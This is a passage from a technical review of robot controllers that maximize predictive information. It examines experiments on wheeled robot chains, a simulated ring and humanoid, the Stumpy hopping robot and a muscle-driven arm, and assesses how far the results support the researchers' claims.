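All six configurations eventually visited the whole arena, so their final coverage entropy doesn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore looked at how fast the entropy rose, and also calculated it within a short sliding window. The windowed value is higher for chains that make long trips in one direction than for chains that keep turning back.

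### Predictive information and exploration

Each run lasted a million updates, or nearly 28 hours of simulated time. The next table lists the PI the controllers had reached by the end and the exploration ranking.

| Configuration | PI of a controller | Share of maximum | PI per robot, from recordings | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 1 controller | 1.66 bits | 42% | 2.60 bits | behind all wheel controllers |
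| 3 robots, 3 controllers | 0.90 bits | 23% | 1.59 bits | behind all wheel controllers |
| 5 robots, 5 controllers | 0.89 bits | 22% | 1.70 bits | behind all wheel controllers |
| 1 robot, 2 controllers | 1.80 bits | 90% | 4.01 bits | third |
| 3 robots, 6 controllers | 0.80 bits | 40% | 2.25 bits | second |
| 5 robots, 10 controllers | 0.84 bits | 42% | 2.39 bits | first |

The PI of a wheel controller is hard to compare with that of a robot controller, because the first describes one speed and the second describes two. Zahedi and colleagues therefore also calculated the PI for each robot's pair of wheels from recordings of the second half of the run. They used 30 bins per wheel, which raises the maximum to 9.81 bits. The 900 combinations of speeds give 810,000 possible pairs of consecutive states, more than the 500,000 recorded points, so the calculated PI values are probably somewhat too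 high.

For any given number of robots, the version with one controller per wheel has the higher predictive information (PI) in the recordings and also explores better. But PI is not a general measure of how well a robot explores, because comparing different bodies gives the opposite result. The five-robot chain with ten controllers explores fastest, with a PI of 2.39 bits per robot. A single robot with two controllers has a PI of 4.01 bits but takes much longer to explore equally well. The single robot with one controller also has a higher PI than the five-robot chain but explores worse.

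Zahedi and colleagues warn that a rise in average predictive information doesn't show how the behavior has changed, and that one has to watch the robot in its surroundings to see that. The learned policies explain the difference.

### How a single robot earns its high score

After learning, the researchers froze the policies and recorded each configuration for another simulated hour. The single robot with two wheel controllers came closest to its maximum. When it drives straight backward, each wheel alternates between fast and slow. When a wheel's reading is fast, its controller gives any command except fast backward. The wheel cannot reverse within a tenth of a second, even if the command is full speed forward, so the next reading is always slow backward. When the reading is slow, the controller commands fast backward 95% of the time, and the wheel speeds up again.

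The other 5% of the time, the wheel can change direction. If only one wheel does so, the robot spins, and if both do, it drives the other way.

We can roughly estimate this pattern's PI. If each of these rare commands takes the wheel to the slow bin of the opposite direction, then over a long run the wheel spends about a quarter of its time in each bin, which gives 2 bits of entropy. The next reading is uncertain only when the wheel is slow, and this uncertainty lowers the PI by about 0.15 bits. The estimate is therefore 1.85 bits, close to the 1.80 that Zahedi and colleagues found.

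If the wheel never changed direction, its speed would alternate between two bins and the PI of the run would be only 1 bit. The rare changes of direction add almost 1 bit more. The long-run neuron of the previous section gains its extra bit the same way.

A random-number generator determines when the change happens. Martius and colleagues later objected to this kind of exploration in general, because the variety comes from outside the robot's own dynamics, and they used deterministic controllers instead.

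### How the wheels of a chain come to agree

In a chain, each wheel's speed depends on its own motor and on all the others. The pushes from the other motors make the wheel's next reading harder to predict from the current one, so predictive information is lower than for a single robot, but they also let the wheels coordinate.

In the learned policy that Zahedi and colleagues describe for the three-robot chain, the controller of a fast-moving wheel commands the same direction about 60% of the time and some speed in the opposite direction about 40% of the time. Suppose the chain is rolling backward and one controller gives a forward command. The other five wheels keep the chain rolling backward and drag the sixth along. The sixth wheel's speed sensor still reads fast backward, so at the next update its controller again has about a 60% chance of pushing with the others, and the single forward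 command has no lasting effect.

Because of the hinges, each wheel's speed reading carries information about the whole chain. A controller has no access to the other wheels' commands, but if those wheels drag its own wheel backward, that wheel turns backward whatever its motor is doing. Each controller responds to the measured speed and is more likely to continue it than to oppose it, so all six tend to push the way the chain is already moving. The policy works the same way in either direction.

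Zahedi and colleagues reason that a chain of three robots turns around only if at least two of them, hence four wheels, receive the opposite command at the same time. They put the probability at about 0.4⁴, or 2.6% per update, but this is the probability for two particular robots. The probability that any two or more of the three switch both wheels is about 7%. The same calculation gives about 3% for at least three robots in a chain of five.

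These figures assume that the commands are independent, and the chain will not always turn, since one opposite command only slows a fast wheel. The comparison still shows why a longer chain keeps going for longer, given that the policies in the five-robot chain are very similar. More robots have to switch at once, which happens by chance less often. A single robot spins if just one of its wheels changes direction.

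So the longer chain makes longer trips because it has more robots, while what each controller does hardly changes. No difference in the policies makes the five-robot chain more determined to get somewhere than the single robot, though it might look that way to an observer who saw it cross the arena.

### Why simpler controllers did better

It is surprising that the wheel controllers coordinated better than the robot controllers. A wheel controller has only one sensor and four possible readings, so it should be worse at coping with the disturbances from the rest of the chain. Moreover, a robot controller can do everything that two wheel controllers can do. To copy them, it only has to multiply their probabilities:

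α(a₁,a₂|s₁,s₂) = α₁(a₁|s₁) α₂(a₂|s₂)

The best robot controller must therefore have at least as much predictive information as the best pair of wheel controllers. Yet the single robot reached only 42% of the maximum with one controller and 90% with two.

One possible reason was that the step size had shrunk too fast, before the larger table had reached a good policy. Zahedi and colleagues ruled this out by trying several other schedules, including a constant step size. The remaining possibility was that the learning rule kept getting stuck in a mediocre policy.

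In a seventh experiment to test this, they multiplied the two learned wheel controllers from the single robot into one robot controller, as in the formula above, and gave it their speed distributions and forward models. Then they let the rule run for another million updates. The policy hardly changed. Its distance from the starting policy (the square root of the summed squared differences between all entries) was 0.0000019. The robot explored as it had with two controllers, and the PI was twice that of a single wheel, as expected for two wheels.

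The larger controller can thus represent the good policy, and the rule stays there once it arrives, but it doesn't get there from a uniform start. This shows only that the policy is a local maximum, or at least a point where the rule stops. However, the policy already reaches about 90% of the possible PI, so a better one could not add much.

Zahedi and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. Every possible policy can be pictured as a point in a space, with its PI as the height of the ground. A robot controller has 16 rows of 16 probabilities, and since each row must add up to 1, it has 240 numbers to adjust. Two wheel controllers have only 24 between them, and their policies form a thin slice through the larger space. The researchers propose that the larger space is full of low hills where a rule that always climbs will get stuck, and that the slice misses most of these hills but passes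 through high peaks.

They say they have not verified this analytically. The seventh experiment fits the explanation, but it used a single robot, and they report no such test for the chains, where the coordination occurs. The explanation also doesn't account for why the slice lies in such a convenient place. Perhaps each wheel's speed depends mainly on its own motor, so treating the wheels separately loses little, but this is less true in a chain.

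The later paper *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) supports the general idea that a small controller can be enough. When the body and surroundings make many policies produce the same observable behavior, a controller doesn't need to be able to represent them all. *Higher coordination with less control* contains an example, in which the single robot's wheel slows down in the same way whichever of three commands it receives. The theory gives a controller size that is sufficient for a given set of behaviors. It explains why simple controllers need not be worse, but not why a learning rule should find better policies with them.

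### Coordination without information maximization

Much of the coordination comes from the hinges, so some of it may not require predictive information. In *Embodied robots driven by self-organized environmental feedback*, Kubandt, Nowak and colleagues (2019) simulated a very similar chain of five two-wheeled cars whose controllers don't maximize any quantity. Each wheel has one neuron with fixed parameters. The neuron receives the wheel's current angle and sets a target position, and a simulated spring pulls the wheel toward that position, much as the rod of a steam engine turns its wheel. If the wheel doesn't turn, the neuron's output settles to a constant value, so the motor doesn't produce a rhythm by itself.

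At low speed, all ten wheels synchronize and the chain drives straight ahead. It wiggles like a snake at higher speeds and swings about irregularly at still higher ones. The chain senses only the angles of its wheels and has no sensor for walls or boxes, but it turns back when it hits a wall. The equations are the same for forward and backward motion, so the chain has a stable pattern of motion in each direction. The wall makes the forward pattern impossible, and the chain switches to the backward one. When it meets a movable box, it bends around the box, pushes it along in a tightening spiral, slows to a stop, and then backs away.

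A wheeled Lego robot in *Self-organized attractoring in locomoting animals and robots* (2024) has controllers of the same family, and a collision can likewise switch it from forward to backward motion. Coupling through the body also matters for legs. In *Information-based centralization of locomotion in animals and robots* (2019), Neveln, Tirumalai and Sponberg measured whether a control signal carries more information about its own limb or about the whole body. In running cockroaches, the activity of a leg muscle carried more information about the average movement of all the legs than about its own leg. In a legged robot, changing only the mechanical coupling could change how centralized the control appeared.

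Coordinated wheels, or a chain that turns back at a wall, are therefore not enough to conclude that a robot is maximizing predictive information. In the experiments by Zahedi and colleagues, the rule adds a way to find suitable controllers. They started from random commands and a table that could represent any memoryless policy, and the rule produced policies that keep the chain moving. Kubandt and colleagues instead chose the form of their controller and its parameters themselves, and their chain cannot drive on level ground if the spring is too weak.

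After that, the rule was no longer needed, and the chain kept exploring with frozen policies. Martius and colleagues later ran a robot chain with the short-window rule from the previous section, whose biases never stop changing. They report, without giving figures, that the robots cooperated and explored better than with the long-run settings. The swinging biases helped the chain free itself when it got stuck.

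## A rolling ring and a humanoid in simulation

The wheeled chains kept exploring after Zahedi and colleagues froze their policies, but the flexible ring that Martius and colleagues simulated stops as soon as its controllers stop changing. The ring therefore shows more clearly what the learning rule adds to the behavior. The same study includes a humanoid whose single controller for all 17 joints required a version of the rule for many sensors and motors at once.

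### Following errors through the loop

With one sensor, the sensitivity of the loop is a single number, L. With 17 joint angles, L becomes a 17 × 17 table called the Jacobian matrix. The entry in row i and column j measures how much a small change in reading j now changes reading i at the next step. The table also includes effects between joints, such as a hip movement that bends a knee.

The rule follows small errors through this table over the two-step window. Call the reading at the start of the window s₀ and the next two s₁ and s₂, and let ψ be the learned prediction of the next reading. The deviations from what the model would have predicted at the start are

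e₁ = s₁ − ψ(s₀)

e₂ = s₂ − ψ(ψ(s₀)) ≈ Le₁ + ξ₂

where ξ₂ is the new prediction error at the second step. If the robot could start from s₀ many times, the values of e₂ would form a cloud. Let M be the covariance matrix of this cloud, which contains the variance of each deviation and the extent to which the deviations vary together. Let D be the covariance matrix of the prediction errors. For small Gaussian errors,

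TiPI = ½ ln det M − ½ ln det D, with M = D + LDLᵀ

The determinant, det, grows with the volume of the cloud. A loop that amplifies small errors spreads out the cloud, which raises the TiPI. With one sensor, the formula reduces to the single neuron's ½ ln(1 + L²).

The logarithm matters for a body with many joints. If the deviations at different joints are independent, ln det M is the sum of the logarithms of their variances, so doubling the tiny variance of a nearly unresponsive joint adds as much as doubling the large variance of a very responsive one.

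Each motor neuron in the humanoid receives all the joint angles, with a separate connection C_ij from every sensor j to every motor i. The forward model is linear, which is too simple for a whole body, but it relearns so quickly that it roughly fits whatever the robot is doing at the moment. The controller changes by

ΔC_ij = ε(u_i e_j − γ_i a_i s_j)

Δh_i = −εγ_i a_i

Here e_j is the deviation at sensor j after the first step. To get u_i, the program multiplies the second deviation, e₂, by the inverse of M, which divides it by its usual spread, and traces the result back through the forward model to motor i. The factor γ_i is 2u_i times the effect of the first deviation on the neuron's input. With one sensor and one motor, ue = γ/(2C), and these formulas become the updates for the single neuron.

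The term u_i e_j is Hebbian because it multiplies a signal at the input of a connection by a signal at its output. Both signals are surprises, or unexpected changes. If a surprise at sensor j comes just before one that motor i can influence, the connection from j to i grows, and the next surprise at j has a larger effect. Alone, this term would push the neurons to the flat ends of tanh. The anti-Hebbian term, −γ_i a_i s_j, counteracts this push, as in the single neuron. In *On the Role of Embodiment for Self-Organizing Robots*, Der (2014) calls this a "productive competition" between a term that drives the robot toward activity and one that keeps its neurons sensitive.

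### The ring

The ring, which Martius and colleagues call the Armband, has 12 hinges and six sliders that lengthen or shorten. Each of the 18 joints has its own neuron, which receives the joint's measured position and sets a target position. The neurons use the one-neuron updates and exchange no signals, so they affect each other only through the body, as the wheels of the chain do.

The researchers deliberately made the motors weak. With strong motors, a command of zero pulls every joint to its middle position, the ring becomes nearly circular, and even a slight push makes it roll. With weak motors, the ring sags under its own weight and has to keep changing shape to travel.

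Martius and colleagues first tried fixed controllers, with C constant and all biases at zero, and found no setting that made the ring travel far. The chain of wheeled robots does travel with such fixed settings, so the ring is a harder case. The test doesn't rule out every fixed controller, because it left out nonzero biases and networks with internal memory. They mention that artificial evolution had produced recurrent networks that roll the ring in a chosen direction. A recurrent network feeds its own past activity back into itself, and they think the fast-changing parameters take over this function in the simpler controller.

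The ring rolled when the biases were free to change and did so fast enough. The researchers tested a range of update rates, running the ring ten times at each rate on an empty plane and measuring how far it travelled in ten simulated minutes. The ring travelled substantial distances only above a threshold rate, and it continued to do so over a very wide range of higher rates.

The single neuron gives a rough idea of how fast the ring's parameters change. At C = 1.2, its bias has to move by about 0.11 between jumps. Martius and colleagues used an update rate of 0.005 for their video of the ring. The bias then needs roughly 55 updates to move that far, which takes a little over two seconds at the ring's 25 updates per second. They used a rate of 0.5 for a run with walls, and at that rate one update could move the bias across the whole range. The ring's parameters thus change about as fast as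 its joints move, or faster.

In the run with walls, the ring rolled left, hit a wall, rolled back to the right over an obstacle, hit the opposite wall and turned back again within 40 seconds. At other times it switched from rolling to jumping. Martius and colleagues argue that the reversal is not an elastic bounce, because they see it mainly when the motors are weak and the body gives way easily. They attribute it to the wall keeping joints from reaching their targets, which changes the sensor readings and, in turn, the commands and biases.

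In the clearest test of the updating, which took only a few seconds, the researchers set the update rate to zero in the middle of a run. The ring stopped, then started to move again when they restored the rate. We would expect this from the behavior of the single neuron, because a frozen neuron with C near 1.2 keeps one of its two resting outputs. Each joint then has a nearly constant target, and the ring comes to rest in a shape where gravity and the motor forces balance.

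The test shows that this controller needs its changing parameters to keep the ring moving, but not that the changes must come from predictive information. In the one-neuron case, the homeokinetic rule changes C and h in the same proportions as the predictive-information rule, only at a different speed, so one could equally say that the ring's neurons reduce their time-loop error.

### The humanoid in four surroundings

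The humanoid's controller has 289 connections and 17 biases, compared with 36 parameters in the whole ring. The humanoid's only sensors measure its 17 joint angles. It has no camera, sense of balance or touch sensors, so it can detect the ground only through the ground's effect on its joints.

Martius and colleagues simulated the humanoid lying on flat ground, hanging from a bungee-like spring, holding on to a high bar, and stuck in a narrow pit. The upper end of the spring could slide sideways, so the robot could in principle have walked. Its hands stayed attached to the high bar but could turn and slide along it.

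In the videos Martius and colleagues describe, a robot on the ground with weak initial connections first lies still while the rule strengthens them. Then it begins a smooth movement, repeats it several times, and gradually shifts to another. The same rule produces different-looking movements in the other environments.

To measure the influence of the environment, the researchers compared the controllers. Every run began with the same parameters, acquired during a preparatory phase on the bungee. In each environment, they ran the robot three times for 40 simulated minutes each, starting it upright, leaning forward by half a degree, and leaning forward by five degrees. The simulation had no added noise, so only the starting pose could make runs in the same environment differ.

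They recorded the connection matrix once per second and calculated how much the matrices differed between each pair of runs. They ignored the signs of the connections in this comparison because the matrices often resemble rotations, and a rotation produces the same kind of movement when its signs are reversed. A clustering program then grouped the most similar runs.

For each environment, all three runs fell into the same group. The pit stood out most, which makes sense because it restricts the joints most, and the high bar came next. The ground and the bungee were less clearly separated, even though the movements look quite different to a human viewer. Similar parameters can therefore produce visibly different behavior when different forces act on the body.

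Since all the runs shared one rule and one set of starting parameters, the differences between the groups must have come from the environments, through their effect on the joint angles. Martius and colleagues say that the controller has "internalized" its physical conditions. This is a fair description, but almost any rule that adjusts a controller to its recent sensor readings could make it reflect those conditions. The clustering is therefore only weak evidence for predictive information in particular, though it is good evidence that the body and surroundings influence the controller.

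### Short movements and a large repertoire

The second analysis measures how many independent movements the humanoid combines at a time. It uses principal component analysis, which finds combinations of joint angles that account for most of the variation in a recording. If a robot swings both arms in time with each other, one component describes both shoulders. If it then holds its arms still and bends both knees together, one component describes that part too, but a recording of both parts needs two.

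Martius and colleagues divided 40-minute recordings of the humanoid on the bungee into chunks of equal length and counted how many components it took to capture 95% of the variance in each. They had earlier tried several other ways to find the dimension of a whole recording, with little success because the movements appeared and disappeared too quickly.

Short chunks needed few components and longer chunks needed more. This fits a robot that does one coordinated movement for a while and then switches to another, so a long recording contains many movements. The count alone doesn't prove this, because any smooth movement looks simple in a short enough window. The researchers also measured how much the six leading components of each ten-second chunk overlapped with those of other chunks. Neighboring chunks overlapped strongly and distant ones mostly did not, as expected if the robot switches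 between movements. Some movements came back after a long absence.

They also ran the robot under two other kinds of control:

| What they analyzed | Result |
|---|---|
| Random motor commands | The highest dimension, as expected for independent signals |
| Joint angles under random commands | A lower dimension, because the body smooths out fast commands |
| Joint angles with the controller frozen | A lower dimension than with updating |
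| Joint angles with updating, at several rates | A dimension that rises with the length of the chunk |

Random commands easily produce high-dimensional behavior, so a high dimension alone is not a sign of coordination. The comparison with the frozen controller shows that updating enlarges the repertoire. Martius and colleagues conclude that their rule produces more complex behavior than "any fixed controller", but this comparison doesn't support so broad a claim. They tested a frozen version of their own single-layer network, and a fixed network with memory might well have a larger repertoire.

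The researchers hope that this kind of exploration can avoid the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the number of possible movements as joints are added. If each of 17 joints had only three positions, the robot would have about 129 million possible poses. A robot that moves from one coordinated pattern to the next ignores most of these combinations and tries movements that suit its body. The analysis supports this description of how the humanoid explores, but the study doesn't test whether exploring this way helps a robot learn a task faster later.

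### More complex movement with less predictive information

For the ring and the humanoid, Martius and colleagues report distances, parameters and dimensions. They report TiPI values only for the single neuron, so their results don't show how much predictive information the larger robots gained. In *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, Martius and Olbrich (2015) measured a robot's predictive information at several stages and found that it went down.

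The researchers simulated a six-legged robot with 18 motorized joints. Its controller was updated by a simplified rule from Der, which replaces each sensor's prediction error with the change in that sensor's reading since the previous step. The researchers stopped the updates after two, four or eight minutes and recorded a million further readings with each frozen controller. By eight minutes, the robot was jumping with its whole body.

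| Updating stopped after | Movement | Dimension | Core complexity | PI at the finest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Regular up-and-down motion | 1.25 | 0.85 nats | about 9 nats |
| 4 minutes | First signs of jumping | 3.36 | 3.91 nats | about 5.5 nats |
| 8 minutes | Whole-body jumping | 3.45 | 4.79 nats | about 4 nats |

The dimension is roughly the number of quantities needed to specify where the robot is in its movement. Core complexity is the part of the predictive information that remains after Martius and Olbrich remove the effects of measurement resolution and the overall size of the movement. At a coarse scale, where small irregularities disappear, both measures rose, while the predictive information at the finest scale fell by more than half.

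This happens because the readings are continuous. If a movement is free of noise, measuring its present state more precisely gives a more precise prediction of its future. For a one-dimensional movement, each halving of the measurement steps then adds one bit of predictive information, without limit. Noise sets a limit, because past a certain precision extra digits don't help predict what comes next. The early up-and-down motion was simple but very regular, so even tiny differences in the readings helped with prediction, while the jumping was richer and noisier.

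A claim that a robot's predictive information has risen or fallen is therefore incomplete without the resolution used to measure it. These measurements show that a rule from this family can make behavior more complex while a standard estimate of predictive information declines. They don't show that the rule failed to raise the short-window TiPI, which is a different quantity, and the simplified rule is related to the original but not identical to it.

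Martius and Olbrich also point out that global maximization of PI would push the dimension of the movement as high as possible, since every additional dimension adds predictive information at fine resolution, whereas the robots' movements are low-dimensional. Global maximization thus can't explain the humanoid's coordinated patterns, and Martius and Olbrich describe the 2013 method as a local procedure with "no global optimization".

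### What the approximations cost

Martius and colleagues write that their controllers change to maximize "(a modified) PI", where PI stands for predictive information. The program that runs the humanoid uses several approximations to the predictive information of a whole time series. Scheunemann and colleagues went through these approximations one by one before using the resulting rule on a physical robot.

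The rule treats the sensor readings as a Markov process, in which each reading depends only on the one before it. The humanoid senses joint angles but not their speeds, so its forward model will mispredict part of even a perfectly regular swing. The rule then amplifies this prediction error as if it were a disturbance.

The calculation covers a window of two steps, which lasts 0.04 seconds for the humanoid, at 50 updates per second, and 0.08 seconds for the ring. It leaves out any regularity that takes longer, such as a full turn of the ring. Because a robot's position in a room barely changes within two steps, Scheunemann and colleagues recommend sensors whose readings do change in that time, such as those for speed or acceleration. They kept the window short because a longer one would require too much computation for a small onboard computer.

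The formula for TiPI assumes small Gaussian errors and treats the loop as linear around its current state. Collisions produce large, sudden errors, so the approximation is worst when the robot's response is most interesting. Scheunemann and colleagues warn against sensors whose readings can drop abruptly, such as distance estimates based on Bluetooth signals. Martius and colleagues suggest using the formula with M and D to define a new objective for errors of any kind. That makes the calculation consistent, but the quantity is no longer predictive information in the original sense.

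As with the single neuron, the rule leaves out the uncertainty term, here ½ ln det D, so it does not penalize movements with unpredictable outcomes. Suppose a one-sensor loop has L = 1 and the same error variance at both steps. The TiPI is then 0.35 nats. If a clumsy landing makes the variance at the second step four times as large, the TiPI falls to ½ ln(1 + ¼), or 0.11 nats, but the rule does not account for this drop.

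The exact gradient averages over all the errors that could have followed the same starting reading. A robot goes through each moment only once, so the program uses the one error that occurred. For a single neuron with independent Gaussian errors, this estimate points the wrong way 25% of the time at L = 1 and about 35% at L = 0.5. These mistakes would cancel out over many steps if the update rate were tiny and shrank toward zero. But the researchers use large rates, so each mistake changes the robot's movement before the next estimate arrives. They call the result "just a rough approximation of the original TiPI" and welcome it because it makes the exploration livelier.

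The ring avoids this last problem because the average for a single neuron has an exact formula. But the formula treats the neuron's joint as if it followed the command, apart from some noise, when in fact the other 17 joints push and pull on it. The program has 18 separate rules, one for each joint, and no term for the TiPI of the whole ring.

Like the single neuron's rule, the humanoid's rule also uses a shortcut, holding the current reading fixed when it calculates the effect of a change in the connections. Martius and colleagues partly make up for this by multiplying γ by a constant, typically 1 or more. They choose the constant by experience, so the experimenter has some influence over how sensitive the robot will be.

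Scheunemann and colleagues concede that the assumptions no longer strictly hold once a robot interacts with its environment, especially with people. They add that this doesn't make the behavior less rich, and the simulations support this. But if the behavior stays rich when the assumptions fail, rich behavior is poor evidence that the robot is maximizing predictive information. It would be more accurate to say that the program keeps changing the controller in a direction that would raise the TiPI of the next two steps if the assumptions held.

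### The objective, the updating and the body

The goal of maximizing predictive information explains the form of the two competing terms, and therefore why the robots neither lie still nor press their joints against their limits for long. It also explains why no one had to adapt the rule to a ring or a humanoid. But this doesn't show that predictive information is the only possible source of the behavior, because Der's version with simple sensor changes also produces coordinated movement. Der justifies that version by what its two terms do, without deriving it from an objective.

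The update speed explains why the ring moves and why the humanoid keeps changing what it does. In Der's simulation of a two-wheeled robot under the simplified rule, the robot wandered irregularly at update rates above 0.01. At 0.001, it went through a series of temporary patterns and then settled into drawing one large circular figure repeatedly. The rule was the same in both cases, and the simulation contained no noise after the start.

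Some robots don't need fast updating, though. The six-legged robot kept jumping after Martius and Olbrich froze its controller. The controller's neurons receive readings from many joints, and suitable connections between joints can sustain a rhythm without further changes. In the ring, each neuron receives readings from only one joint, and the neuron's oscillating bias supplies the rhythm.

The movements that appear depend on the body. Der hung the same 17-joint humanoid from a bungee and gave each joint its own neuron, all with the same fixed connection strength and no learning. If that strength was negative enough, each command pushed its joint back toward the other side, the joint overshot because of its inertia, and the command reversed. After bobbing up and down for a while, the robot settled into a motion much like running, with its arms, legs and hips in a steady rhythm, and it usually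 returned to this motion after a push. Only forces passing through the body linked the joints. On the ground, the same controllers produced nothing of interest.

A humanoid's limbs can move together without a learning rule or an objective, but in Der's experiment the researcher had to find the right connection strength and hang the robot where it could move freely. With the learning rule, the robot both finds and leaves coordinated movements in several environments.

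An experiment could help separate the effect of the objective from that of the updating by using timers to swing the ring's 18 biases back and forth, at the speed and strength that the rule produces. Martius and colleagues report no such experiment. If the ring still rolled, climbed and turned back, much of its apparent purpose would come from having joints that keep moving in a flexible body. Otherwise, the way the rule ties each bias to the movement of its joint would be essential.

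## Experiments on physical robots

*Self-exploration of the stumpy robot with predictive information maximization* (Martius, Jahn and colleagues, 2014) reports the first test on a physical robot of the rule for raising predictive information (PI). The ring and the humanoid existed only in a physics simulator, and Der and Liebscher's wheeled robots, though real machines, ran the homeokinetic rule.

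### Stumpy

Stumpy is a hopping robot from the University of Zurich. *Design and Control of a Pendulum Driven Hopping Robot* (Iida, Dravid and Paul) describes an early model, Stumpy II, which weighs about 1.9 kg and is built from two T-shaped frames. The lower T stands upside down on four springy feet. The upper T is upright, with weights on the ends of its crossbar. A motor at the waist swings the upper body from side to side like an upside-down pendulum, and a motor at the shoulder turns the crossbar.

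Iida and colleagues worked out by hand how to make this body walk. The waist motor runs one way until the joint reaches a set angle, then reverses. If the voltage is too low, the feet hardly leave the ground. The swing resonates with the body and produces stable hopping only within a small range of voltages. The shoulder motor reverses whenever the waist motor does. The robot walks forward or backward depending on whether the two joints swing in step or in opposition, and unequal shoulder voltages make it turn.

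The PI rule contains none of this. It also had to work with acceleration sensors whose signals were very noisy and had sharp peaks. These peaks could easily have disrupted the rule's updates, because the updates multiply one deviation from the predicted readings by another.

The robot moved anyway, and in one video it starts with small movements and, after someone moves it to another place, travels with large swings, either straight or in curves. In other videos it turns on the spot or travels fast with hardly any swing. Iida and colleagues had programmed the earlier model to walk straight and turn on the spot, so the body probably makes these movements easy to find.

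Martius, Jahn and colleagues also filmed Stumpy swinging far to one side and bringing its upper body back to the middle just before it would tip over. The rule has no term for falling, though an observer might say that the robot was keeping its balance. In another video, the robot tries various movements and falls a lot.

For two further videos, the researchers put Stumpy in a wok, which can rock or roll on its curved base. The robot amplified a slight spontaneous rocking until the wok revolved. When someone stopped the wok by hand, the controller started the same motion again. The rule has no record of an interrupted activity, although the restart looks like persistence. The connections that had sustained the motion were probably still in place, and the wok still rocked in the same way.

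### Holding the robot

When Stumpy tipped over in one run, someone picked it up and held it to demonstrate that it does not move without feedback from its surroundings. The researchers qualify this with "at least not without adaptation to the new situation". The rule keeps changing the controller, so a robot held for long enough might start to move in some new way.

If someone held Stumpy II by its base while it ran the hand-designed controller, the waist would still reach its set angle and reverse, so the upper body would keep swinging. With the PI rule, the movement depended on how the whole robot responded to being on the ground. The demonstration supports the earlier claim that this behavior comes from the robot and its surroundings interacting. However, it was a single brief episode, and it doesn't show that the PI objective causes this dependence.

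### Differential extrinsic plasticity

In 2015, Der and Martius introduced another learning rule, differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), which they first applied to simulated robots. Neuroscientists use "plasticity" to mean changes in the strength of connections. *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots* derives the rule from a property of repetitive movements. When a robot walks steadily, its joint angles keep changing, but the correlations between those changes stay constant. The average product of two joints' changes is the same in every cycle, positive if the joints swing in step and negative if they swing in opposition. A controller that depends only on these averages can therefore stay the same while the body moves.

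The rule changes the connection C_ij from sensor j to motor i by

τΔC_ij = b_i ṡ_j − C_ij

Here ṡ_j is the change in reading j from one step to the next, and τ sets how many past updates still matter. The factor b_i is the change in motor command i that would account for how the readings changed a moment later. The program calculates it by passing those later changes through a map from sensors to motors. For the arm described below, this map is fixed and essentially pairs each muscle with its own sensor. The term −C_ij makes a connection fade if nothing renews it.

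Suppose reading 1 rises by 0.02 while the others stay the same, and reading 2 rises by 0.01 a moment later. The factor b₂ is then 0.01. A later version of the rule divides the product b_i ṡ_j by the sum of the squared changes, here 0.0004, which gives 0.5. If τ is 100 updates, the connection from sensor 1 to motor 2 grows from 0 to 0.005 in one update, and it approaches 0.5 if the pattern keeps recurring. A rise in reading 1 then makes motor 2 push reading 2 upward, which strengthens the pattern that produced the connection.

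A more conventional rule would multiply ṡ_j by the actual change in the motor command. A controller whose connections are all zero would then never start, because its commands would never change. Under DEP, gravity or a push can change the sensor readings enough for the first connections to grow.

DEP does not follow the gradient of PI. It uses changes in the readings, whereas the PI rule uses the readings themselves and their prediction errors. The PI rule also has to invert a matrix that describes the noise, which DEP does not need to do. DEP's controllers have no biases, so the swinging bias that makes the single neuron reverse can't be what moves these robots. Der and Martius (2017), in *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots*, report that PI maximization leads to high-dimensional behavior, while DEP produces low-dimensional, mostly periodic patterns.

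DEP can still be written as the pursuit of an objective. Let ȧ be the actual change in the motor commands, and let the controller reduce

|b − ȧ|²

This quantity is zero when the readings change exactly as the controller's own commands would have changed them. Der and Martius describe it as a measure of the controller's "illusion" that it is the sole author of what happens next. For small commands, ȧ is approximately Cṡ, so moving C down the slope changes it in proportion to

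bṡᵀ − Cṡṡᵀ

If the readings vary equally in every direction over a cycle, the second term is proportional to C, and the DEP rule follows.

A motionless robot also brings this objective to zero, since neither its readings nor its commands change. Unlike the earlier objective, this one doesn't rule out doing nothing. Der and Martius rule it out by rescaling the connections into each motor neuron so that the feedback keeps a set strength, κ. They find a suitable value by raising κ gradually until the robot becomes active.

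### An arm with muscles and tendons

Der and Martius tested DEP on a robotic arm with a ball joint at the shoulder and nine artificial muscles. In each muscle, a motor pulls a tendon against a spring. Engineers find such arms hard to control. Tendons can go slack or tangle, and a slack tendon can let the shoulder slip out of its socket. Pulling one tendon also changes the tension in all the others, so the same pose can result from infinitely many combinations of forces.

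Each muscle's sensor reading is the length of its tendon plus the extension of its spring. The controller receives the nine current readings and the nine from half a second earlier, so it has 162 connections, all of which start at zero. The researchers then attached various objects to the arm without changing the controller's settings.

| Object attached to the arm | Movement that developed |
|---|---|
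| A weight hanging from the tip | The arm moves in a circle and the weight swings around |
| A half-filled bottle, mounted horizontally | Shaking along the bottle's axis |
| A half-filled bottle, mounted vertically | Shaking mainly up and down, again along the axis |
| A bar or wheel that can revolve | The arm turns it |
| A brush, with a table underneath | Wiping |

The hanging weight shows how these movements start. At first, every connection is zero and the motors hold the tendons at their initial lengths. Gravity or a slight touch changes the tension in the springs, and the first connections grow. The motors then move slightly and set the weight swinging. The weight pulls on the arm and stretches the springs, so the readings change in the rhythm of the swing. The rule strengthens the connections that fit this rhythm, until the arm and the weight move together in a steady circle.

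Der and Martius write that the robot "may be said to recognize the object's identity", because it responds to each object with a particular movement, but this uses "recognize" loosely. Any springy arm moves differently with a pendulum than with a bottle, even without a controller. The learning rule amplifies the object's natural motion and keeps it going. But recognition usually also means that a system can use the difference between objects for something else, such as choosing what to do with them, and the arm doesn't use it that way.

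The researchers also calculated which patterns of movement the loop would amplify or damp, how quickly small differences between states grew, and how the timing of the sensor signals related to that of the motor signals. They did not measure PI. Estimating it requires long recordings of repetitive behavior, such as those Martius and Olbrich made in simulation, but the controller changes the arm's behavior within seconds or minutes.

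### Reversing at a wall without learning

The arm has no PI objective but still has a learning rule. In *Kick Control*, Sándor, Nowak and colleagues (2018) built a Lego robot with neither. It has two driven wheels and a third that only supports it. Simulated springs turn the driven wheels, and each has two neurons instead of the one used in the chain of cars that Kubandt and colleagues later studied, which is also driven by simulated springs.

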